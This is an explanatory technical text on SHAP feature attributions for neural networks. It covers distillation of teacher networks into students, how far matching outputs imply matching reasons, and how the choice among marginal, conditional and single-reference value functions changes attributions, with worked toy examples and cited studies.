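# SHAP explanations of black-box neural networks and their limits as ground truth

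## Why an opaque teacher network needs a separate explainer

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among the input features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. Each feature's share may be positive or negative. SHAP calculates the shares using the Shapley value, which game theorists use to split a payoff among players who earned it together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. People often apply it to neural networks because the reasons for a network's output are hard to find in the network itself.

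An opaque network is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term covers both functions too complicated for any person to follow and functions that a company keeps secret. A deep network is normally a black box because of its complexity. Its owner has every weight and could in principle redo the arithmetic by hand, but working through a few million multiplications would not explain why the network gave a particular output. The owner can instead run a separate procedure, called an explainer, on the trained network to produce a post-hoc explanation. SHAP is one explainer, and others include LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

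Most of these explainers return a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers giving each feature's share in the prediction. For example, suppose a network outputs the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. On the input (+1, +1) the output is 1, while the average output is 0. Fixing either input alone leaves the average at 0, and fixing both moves it to 1, so SHAP gives each input one half. On (+1, −1) the output is −1, and each input gets minus one half. Both attributions are correct, but you can't tell from either one that the network multiplies its inputs.

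### How a student learns from a teacher

Knowledge distillation always leaves two networks to explain, which makes explanations harder to judge. It trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, usually because the small one takes less computation to run. Buciluă and colleagues fitted a compact model to the predictions of a large ensemble in 2006. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its familiar form. It starts from the observation that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information that a label like "car" leaves out. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

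The teacher's probabilities do hold it, though in numbers so small that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Say the logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities come to 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At $T=5$ they come to 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and the order among the wrong answers now counts for something. The student trains at the same high temperature to match these soft targets, usually with a second and lighter term that rewards the correct label, and goes back to $T=1$ for use. Because softening shrinks the training signal by a factor of about $T^2$, the soft-target term gets a weight of $T^2$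 to keep the two terms in proportion. The recipe has lasted: *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) uses output matching too, and leaves the matching of hidden layers as a possible extension.

Training a small student network to match a large teacher's outputs works surprisingly well, and can pass on more than the answers to particular images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network of Hinton and colleagues made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained without any regularisation made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it gave each digit, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once they had corrected a single number, its bias against the missing class.

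### Why equal outputs are weak evidence of equal reasons

The training objective does not refer to input features. It compares the student's class probabilities with the teacher's on the training images, so a student that reproduces the teacher's probabilities scores well however it computes them. Hinton and colleagues think of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a perfect student would raise no concern, because two networks that agree on every possible input also respond in the same way to every change of input. In practice, students match their teachers only on a sample of inputs.

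Student networks trained to copy a teacher often fail to match its predictions. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalisation, how well it performs on new data. With a small network on MNIST and many extra digits, student and teacher gave the same top answer on over 99% of test images. With a ResNet-56, a larger image network, on the hundred-class photo set CIFAR-100, agreement was much lower, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could have copied it exactly. Stanton and colleagues identify optimisation as a key reason, because training fails to find the matching student even when one exists. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, test accuracy also fell as fidelity rose, so an accurate student is not necessarily a faithful one. *On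 the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between teacher–student agreement and student performance in language models.

A student network can match its teacher's outputs on all the available data and still rely on different features. If two features always occur together in that data, the student may learn to use the one its teacher ignores. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Good Teachers Explain* using Waterbirds-100, a set of bird pictures in which the training images always show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. Their teacher had extra training that steered it towards the bird, and it scored 99.0% on the familiar pairings and 61.2% on reversed ones, such as a landbird against water. When they distilled it in the ordinary way into students of four different architectures, those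 students scored between 20.5% and 27.5% on the reversed pairings.

Chance accuracy is 50%. Students that do well on familiar pictures and fall this far below chance on reversed ones must be following the background. In a parallel experiment with B-cos networks, a design whose own weights yield an explanation, no model dropped below 94.9% on the familiar pairings, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The teacher's 61.2% is well above the students' scores but not far above chance, so the teacher was hardly relying on the bird alone.

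Other evidence suggests that a distilled student does inherit some of its teacher's behaviour. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, compared distilled students with students of the same design trained alone. Using Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions behind a classification, they found that the distilled student's map was closer to the teacher's more often than chance would predict. The results for colour were clearer. A teacher trained on colour-shifted images kept its answer on 92.5% of images after such a shift, compared with 71.3% for an independent student. A student distilled from that teacher kept its answer on 82.1%, closing about half the gap, although it had never trained on a shifted image. The benefit shrank considerably when the teacher lacked the colour training, which rules out a general side effect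 of distillation. Students inherited less in other pairings, and distillation from a transformer into a convolutional network, a quite different architecture, did not make the student any more prone to the images that fooled its teacher.

Distillation makes a student behave more like its teacher, by an amount that depends on the architectures and the data, but their internal workings may still differ. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found low alignment between the hidden-layer features of teacher and student, even when both networks started from the same initial weights. This does not show that they rely on different input features, because two networks can encode the same evidence in different ways, but it removes one reason to assume that the student is a small copy of the teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared 20 teachers, 20 distilled students and 20 independently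 trained baselines on a common set of learned features, and found that the teachers used fewer features per image than the baselines.

This also happens outside distillation. In 2001, Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" to statistics for cases where many different models fit the same data equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes the version that matters for explanations, in which two models make similar predictions on the same input but show different feature importances. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), random starting weights and the order of the training data typically lead to distinct networks with nearly identical accuracy, which may rely on different evidence even where their predictions agree.

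### What to do about a teacher that nobody can read

Outputs alone do not settle which features the teacher uses, so finding out requires another method. Rudin argues that if a decision matters enough to need an explanation, the black box should be replaced with a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a sparse scoring formula. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth" for structured data with meaningful features, where deep networks and simple classifiers tend to perform about equally well after proper preprocessing. In her work on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the readable ones helped her team find errors in the data. She also reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely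 used in American courts.

The argument is strong for tables of this kind. It is weaker for images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in performance, although she adds that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing performance. The argument also doesn't help someone who already has a teacher network and must explain what that particular network does.

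Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanation as such. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be equal to it, making the black box superfluous, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. This holds for a stand-in model meant to reproduce the original's predictions, but it does not quite fit SHAP. An attribution for one input does not predict anything about other inputs, and it can be exactly right about the quantity it reports. Her Siberian husky example is a stronger objection to SHAP. The heat map of evidence for "husky" in one photograph looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so a map may show correctly where a network draws its evidence and still leave out how the network uses it. The same problem arises with the toy network that multiplies.

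A less drastic course is to keep the teacher and distil it into a student that people can read. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, train a student of the form

$$\hat F(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

on the teacher's outputs. Each $h_i$ is a curve that shows how the contribution of feature $i$ changes over the feature's whole range. Tan and colleagues call it a feature shape. It tells more than an attribution, which corresponds to a single point on the curve. To check that the curves follow the teacher, they trained a network on pneumonia records in which they had cut some measurements into bins, and gave the student only the uncut measurements. The student's curves showed steps at the bin edges, which it could have got only from the teacher's outputs.

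Tan and colleagues also compared their students with other global summaries on five tabular datasets, including a summary they built from SHAP values. On a loan-scoring dataset, the typical error in reproducing the teacher's output was 1.7 for the additive students and 4.8 for the SHAP-based summary. On a credit dataset, the errors were nearly equal, at about 0.15 and 0.16. SHAP is designed to explain single predictions, so they had to convert its values into a global summary for the comparison.

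The additive student leaves out interactions, so its curves show only the best additive approximation of anything the teacher does with two features jointly. For the network that multiplies its two inputs, that approximation is zero, so both curves would be flat and a reader would conclude that neither input matters. Tan and colleagues can add terms for pairs and triples of features, but the plots become harder to read. The student is also a second network, as discussed on the previous pages, and its agreement with the teacher on a sample proves little about the teacher's reasons. An additive student's error can at least be measured, and a large error suggests that the curves are a poor description of the teacher.

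Post-hoc explanation requires no retraining and loses no accuracy, because it leaves the teacher unchanged. It does not discard interactions either, because SHAP splits the product in the toy case between the two inputs. But someone has to compute the attribution for each input separately, choose what it means for a feature to be absent, and find out how far to trust the result. Rudin notes that anyone who troubleshoots such a system has to troubleshoot both the teacher and the explainer.

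In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue for distilling from teachers that explain themselves, because a student can learn nothing from local attributions. The same feature value receives different attributions in different inputs, so the function from features to explanations is "simply undefined". They build a teacher from separate subnetworks, one for each group of features, and add up the subnetworks' log-probabilities to get the prediction. Each subnetwork's output serves as the explanation for its group and stays the same whenever the group's values do. They prove that these outputs are Shapley values of a suitably chosen game. On CIFAR-100, a small student reached 68.72% accuracy alone and 70.39% with ordinary distillation. A student of similar size reached 73.50% with the self-explaining teacher, but it also had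 the grouped architecture, which may account for some of the gain.

The argument's premise is true, but its conclusion does not follow. In the toy network, as Chowdhury and colleagues describe, a first input of +1 receives a SHAP value of one half when the second input is +1 and minus one half when it is −1. But a student receives both inputs, and the SHAP value is always half their product. In general, an exact SHAP value is fixed once the model, the input and the settings are fixed. Two experiments, neither of which used SHAP, suggest that students can use attributions. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps as well as its outputs, agreement with the teacher rose from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 training images per class, but only from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full dataset. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*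 (2026), students that received a translation model's attribution maps came closer to its translations by 20 to 30 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for the better attribution methods. Because those students did not have to produce the maps themselves, the result shows that the maps carry information about the teacher, but not that a student can learn to generate them.

Self-explaining teachers have drawbacks too. Chowdhury and colleagues concede that accuracy drops as the groups get smaller and the explanation finer. A teacher with the two toy inputs in separate groups could not learn to multiply them, and one with both in the same group would return a single number for the pair. Newer designs apply the idea to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fixes a list of concepts before training, routes every output through them, and determines during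 training what an absent concept means. According to the same paper, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model out of many equally good ones. A self-explaining design can therefore remove the need for a separate explainer, but another training run may still produce a network that relies on different reasons.

### What "ground truth" can refer to

Most teachers in use are not self-explaining, so researchers who want to compare a student's reasons with its teacher's need a separate explanation of the teacher. For example, in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) train part of their student to reproduce SHAP maps of the teacher, and they call these maps ground truth explanations. "Ground truth" can mean at least three things here, and a SHAP map may be right in one sense and wrong in another.

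"Ground truth" can mean the exact SHAP value, which is the Shapley value, free of estimation error, for a specified model, input, set of reference data and rule for absent features. For a large network, a SHAP program usually returns an estimate, which is judged against the exact value.

Ground truth can also mean the model's behaviour, that is, how its output changes when its input changes. An exact SHAP value measures something different, so the two can differ without either being wrong. In the toy network, the first input has an exact SHAP value of one half at (+1, +1), yet flipping that input moves the output from 1 to −1, a change of 2.

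Third, people use the phrase for data truth, meaning which features are related to the outcome in the world. A good explanation of a Waterbirds student would put most of the weight on the background, which would be correct as an account of the model's behaviour. Someone who judged the explanation by what makes a bird a waterbird would call it wrong, and would be blaming the explainer for the network's fault. The opposite mistake is to treat an accurate account of a model as a discovery about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against this and names the Rashomon effect as a main cause. When many models fit the data equally well but use different features, explaining any one of them cannot settle which features matter in the world.

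The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and Rudin argues that a score based only on those two factors could have produced the same fit. The pattern in the data therefore could not show whether COMPAS itself uses race as an input.

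### Reruns, rival explainers and different networks

Two attributions for the same input can differ for several unrelated reasons. If the explainer draws random samples, a second run on the same network gives somewhat different numbers (rerun variation). SHAP and LIME give different numbers because they compute different quantities (explainer disagreement), a problem that 84% of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had met in their daily work. The result bears on how two networks differ (a between-network difference) only when the analyst applies the same explainer, with the same settings, to both.

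| Comparison | Held fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun variation | Network, input, explainer and its settings | The explainer's random draws |
| Explainer disagreement | Network, input | The explainer |
| Between-network difference | Input, explainer and its settings | The network |

An analyst who runs a sampling version of SHAP once on a teacher and once on its student gets a gap between the two explanations that includes rerun variation, whether or not the networks differ. The size of that variation is the noise floor, and a smaller gap is not evidence that the networks differ. A larger gap shows that the explainer's output depends on which network it explains, but not that distillation failed, since two networks trained separately on the same data would differ as well. The comparison therefore also needs a control that shows how much agreement arises merely because both networks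 are good at the task. Stanton and colleagues built one for predictions by distilling a second student from an unrelated teacher, and Ojha and colleagues used independently trained students for the same purpose.

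## Defining a SHAP value and what an absent feature means

Comparing a teacher's explanation with its student's requires an exact definition of a SHAP value. The definition combines Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing a payoff with a rule for what a network outputs when some of its features are absent. Researchers broadly agree on the sharing rule but disagree about how to handle absent features, and that choice can change every number in an attribution.

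### Averaging over every order of arrival

Shapley considered games in which any group of players can earn an amount together. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and a coalition is a set of features that count as present while the rest count as absent. The value function $v$ gives an amount $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. When player $i$ joins $S$, the amount changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution to $S$.

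A player's marginal contribution depends on which players have already joined. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) give the example of three men who win money based on the best score among them. The first man answers five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so together they win 5 dollars. If the first man arrives before the second, he adds 5 dollars. If he arrives after the second, he adds only 1 dollar, because the second man has already secured 4.

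Shapley's solution is to average what each player adds over every possible order of arrival. The first man adds 5 dollars in the three of six orders where he comes before the second, and 1 dollar in the other three, so his share is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 dollars. The second man adds 4 dollars when he comes before the first and nothing otherwise, so he gets 2 dollars. The third never adds anything and gets nothing. The shares add up to 5 dollars because the contributions in each order sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.

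With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders, but many of them put the same players ahead of player $i$. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$: there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players ahead and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those behind. With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The first man adds 5 to the empty coalition, 1 to the second man, 5 to the third man and 1 to both, which again gives 3.

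The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each feature, so programs usually estimate it from a sample of coalitions when the network is large.

### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee treat an attribution as a small model in its own right. Their additive explanation model is

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant $\phi_0$ is the output with no features present. Six earlier methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, share this form and differ in how they arrive at the numbers $\phi_i$.

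They then require three properties. Local accuracy means that the explanation adds up to the network's output, so that $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$ when every feature is present. Missingness means that a feature the input lacks, such as a word that does not occur in a text, gets an attribution of zero. This requirement has no effect in a table where every cell has a value. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its attribution must be at least as large too. According to their uniqueness theorem, only the Shapley formula gives an additive explanation with all three properties.

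*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample to the theorem. The counterexample uses one fixed order of arrival and gives each player whatever he adds in that order. If the three men always arrive as first, second and third, the first man collects all 5 dollars. The shares add up to the total, and a man who starts contributing more to every coalition never gets a smaller share, so the scheme has all three properties but is not Shapley's. It lacks symmetry, the requirement that two players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee's proof relies on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young that includes symmetry, which they had taken to be redundant. With symmetry added back, Shapley's scheme is again the only one that qualifies.

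A limitation that is harder to repair is that the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given. Two analysts who start from different value functions get different attributions, each unique for its own $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions of SHAP make the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little far, since the theorem does determine the attribution once someone has fixed $v$. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value function to another.

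### What stands in for an absent feature

In the quiz, an absent man can stay at home, but a network needs a number for each of its fixed inputs, so a program must put something in place of an absent feature. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" and define three common versions. Below, $x_S$ stands for the values of the present features and $\bar S$ for the set of absent ones.

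The simplest version takes absent values from a single reference input $r$, such as a black image or an average customer:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Marginal SHAP uses a whole collection of reference inputs, the background data. It fills the absent features from each background row in turn, regardless of the present features, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

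Conditional SHAP also averages, but only over values that are consistent with the present features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

If a loan applicant's income is present and the rent is absent, marginal SHAP draws the rent from all applicants, while conditional SHAP draws it from applicants with that income. Both give the same result when the features are independent. The literature has several names for each version, which makes the debate seem to have more positions than it does.

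| Value function | What fills an absent feature | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference | The same fixed value every time | Baseline |
| Marginal | Values from the background data, whatever the present features are | Interventional, off-manifold |
| Conditional | Values consistent with the present features | Observational, on-manifold |

The definition of a SHAP value includes the background data as well as the network and the input. The background data determine $v(\varnothing)$, the average output when no features are present, and therefore the total $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ that is divided among the features. For example, this total is different when a loan refusal is explained against all applicants than when it is explained against only successful applicants.

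Even with the same data, SHAP values depend on how the program draws values for the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a function that multiplies two binary features, which are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. If the program draws whole rows, the average output is 0.5, and the features share a total of 0.5 on the input (1, 1). If it draws each feature separately, the average output is 0.25, and they share 0.75. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, takes the values of all absent features from the same row, while an older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws them separately.

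### One prediction with four exact explanations

Suppose a network takes two binary inputs, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $f(a,b) = a$, so it ignores $b$. In the data, each input is 1 in 50% of cases, and the two are equal in 90%. We want to explain the network's output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

When $a$ is present, the output is 1 under every value function, so $v(\{a\}) = v(\{a,b\}) = 1$. The differences come from the other two coalitions, $\varnothing$ and $\{b\}$.

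| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{b\})$ | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reference (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which $a$ and $b$ can be added. If $b$ is added first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because $a$ is 1 in 90% of the cases where $b$ is 1, and $a$ then adds the remaining 0.1. If $a$ is added first, it contributes 0.5 and $b$ adds nothing. The averages are 0.3 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$. Under marginal SHAP, adding $b$ changes nothing in either order, because the program still draws $a$ from the whole background.

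All four attributions are exact, so more sampling would not make them agree. They differ because they define an absent feature differently. Marginal SHAP explains the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.5. With the reference (0, 0), SHAP explains the difference between 1 and the output of 0 at that reference, and attributes all of it to $a$. At the reference (1, 0) the network also outputs 1, so there is no difference to explain. A feature that has the same value in the reference and the input always gets an attribution of zero, because swapping one value for the other changes nothing. With a black reference image, black pixels therefore always get zero, even if the network depends on the dark parts of the picture.

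Marginal SHAP averages single-reference explanations over the background rows. In the example, $a$ gets a value of 1 when compared with the half of the rows where $a = 0$ and a value of 0 when compared with the half where $a = 1$, so its average is 0.5.

Exact SHAP values can also be uninformative. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature that appears in none of the irreducible rules for a prediction can rank above a feature that appears in at least one. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHAP is uninformative, as the paper defines the term, about decision trees of unrestricted depth.

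### A definition and an approximation that differ

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which reduces it to the marginal expectation. For the two-input network, their definition gives (0.3, 0.2), but Kernel SHAP, with the same data as background, approximates (0.5, 0). The assumption fails whenever features are correlated, which they nearly always are, and the program does not warn the user.

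Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list what each method defines and what it computes, and find the same mismatch in an earlier sampling method. A program's name does not always identify the value function it uses. Kumar and colleagues class one version of Tree SHAP, the algorithm for decision trees, as conditional. But Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared Tree SHAP's output with conditional and marginal values on a survey of drug use and found it closer to the marginal values.

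Researchers could then remove the inconsistency either by developing better approximations of the conditional expectation or by keeping the marginal computation and changing the definition.

### The causal case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should keep its approximation because it is already correct, and that moving it closer to the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

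Their argument separates the features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the network. An applicant's income and rent are related in the world, possibly through causes that nobody has measured. At the keyboard, though, one can type in a different income and leave the rent as it is. The numbers entered cause the output, and that is all the causal knowledge the argument needs. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal analysis, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the inputs in $S$ by hand, in contrast to observing that they have those values. If $Y$ is the network's output, then

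$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. Setting some inputs by hand breaks their connection with the others, but the others stay connected among themselves. This is also a reason to draw whole rows from the background.

Conditional SHAP describes what an observer learns about the output from seeing a feature. Someone who sees that $b$ is 1 has good reason to expect an output of 1, and $b$'s SHAP value of 0.2 reflects this, although changing $b$ would have no effect. Janzing and colleagues use the same network with two features that are always equal, and conditional SHAP then gives $a$ and $b$ 0.25 each. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never adds anything gets nothing, because the rule applies to $v$ rather than $f$. The conditional $v$ rises when $b$ joins, even though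 $f$ does not depend on $b$.

This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven. They found a second problem when they took the conditional averages directly from the records. Precise measurements rarely repeat, and if a patient's value is unique for every feature, any one of those values identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets the entire difference between the output and the average, so averaging over the orders gives all ten features equal shares. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal. Knowing the true distribution would remove the equal shares, which come from the estimation method, but unused features would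 still get non-zero values.

Janzing and colleagues also report numerical tests in which marginal SHAP had the smaller errors. The tests used linear models and took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution for a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$. That expression is the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, so the tests are weak evidence. The causal argument is convincing without them if the question is how the output responds when somebody changes the inputs.

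### The case for a single reference

Sundararajan and Najmi also criticise conditional SHAP, but they prefer a single reference. They prove a uniqueness theorem whose requirements apply to the network $f$ instead of the value function. An input that $f$ ignores must get zero attribution. Switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its attribution. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Single-reference SHAP is the only method that meets these requirements together with linearity and symmetry.

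The theorem still requires someone to choose the reference, and in the two-input example the references (0, 0) and (1, 0) led to opposite conclusions about $a$. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. For example, someone refused a loan could earn a missing diploma but can't change their age. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets a value of zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. When no reference stands out, they suggest averaging over many, as marginal SHAP does.

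### Inputs that could never occur

Combining any income with any rent can produce an applicant who could not exist. In the two-input example, marginal SHAP combines $a = 1$ with $b = 0$ half of the time, although only 10% of real cases with $a = 1$ have $b = 0$. This does no harm there because the network ignores $b$. It might do harm in a case Kumar and colleagues describe, where a third feature is always the product of the first two. If the third value is replaced with one from another row, it no longer equals that product. The network was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them could be almost anything, but that output is still used to calculate the SHAP values.

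Frye and colleagues make this the main argument for conditional SHAP, and they tested it on data where the right answer was known. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector that found every odd point, then checked whether SHAP gave its five largest values to the five odd features. Marginal SHAP failed on a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and on two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP did worse because it fills in absent features from other rows, which mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and creates new outliers that the detector reacts to.

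This is good evidence that marginal SHAP can miss what makes a point unusual, but weaker evidence that it misdescribes the detector. The known answer comes from how Frye and colleagues made the data, while the marginal values correctly describe how the detector reacts to the spliced points.

Their other main argument is that conditional SHAP must give the same explanation to networks that agree on all realistic inputs, because it only uses outputs on those inputs, while marginal SHAP can give them different explanations. For example, if the other inputs together reveal a person's sex, a network can stop using the sex entry, infer sex from the rest, and still make the same decisions. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same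 prediction for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal SHAP value of sex fell to zero in the second network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both.

The zero that marginal SHAP gives to an unused feature is dangerous for an auditor who worries about discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers deliberately built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP uses. Conditional SHAP can give credit to an unused feature, which can help the auditor but is a serious drawback for someone comparing a teacher with its student. Suppose the teacher outputs $a$, the student outputs $b$, and the two features are always equal. On the input (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25) for both networks, while marginal SHAP gives (0.5, 0) for the teacher and (0, 0.5) for the student.

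In the training set of bird pictures used by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, every waterbird appeared against water. With those pictures as the data, conditional SHAP could not distinguish a network that uses the bird from one that uses the background. The two networks' outputs differ only on inputs that the data do not contain, and marginal SHAP creates such inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

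*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. Marginal SHAP is true to the model and conditional SHAP is true to the data, so an analyst should decide which they want.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first case with loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional ranking, where some steps replaced features that the model did not use. As Chen and colleagues recognise, this result is to be expected. The score of a logistic regression, before its conversion to a probability, is linear, and the marginal SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is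 exactly the change that results from replacing the feature with its average. The experiment clearly shows what marginal SHAP measures, but its result was almost certain in advance.

Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to include those omitted genes.

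The same experiment also suggests a faster alternative, which is to use marginal SHAP with an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This did about as well, and the elastic net took seconds to fit, compared with six hours on a laptop for the conditional calculation. All of these experiments used linear models, so they don't show how well either approach would work for discovery with a deep network.

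"True to the data" also needs a qualification, because conditional SHAP explains the network's output, which may be wrong about the world. Frye and colleagues show that if the network's probabilities match the true ones, the conditional $v(S)$ is the probability of the outcome given the present features. They checked this by predicting LSD use from ten other survey answers. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions, and the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional SHAP values of the single full model. This agreement is not guaranteed for a poor network. In the two-input example, the 0.2 measures what $b$ reveals about the network's output, but $b$ could be useless for predicting the actual outcome.

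### Objections to both choices

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". They object that the marginal version uses the unrealistic inputs described above, and that the conditional version's values depend on which features the analyst chooses to list.

The two-input example shows this if we add $c$, a copy of $b$ that the network also ignores. Now $a$ comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 0.5, and in the others it adds 0.1. Its conditional SHAP value drops from 0.3 to about 0.23, while $b$ and $c$ get about 0.13 each. The two inputs that the network ignores now have more combined credit than the one it uses. Marginal SHAP still gives 0.5 to $a$ and nothing to the others.

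Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. Their model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the features being explained, conditional SHAP assigned it some importance and reduced the importance of the others. Chen and colleagues see some value in this because it can reveal that a model depends on a sensitive feature through its proxies. But Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could then produce different numbers only because one included a redundant feature.

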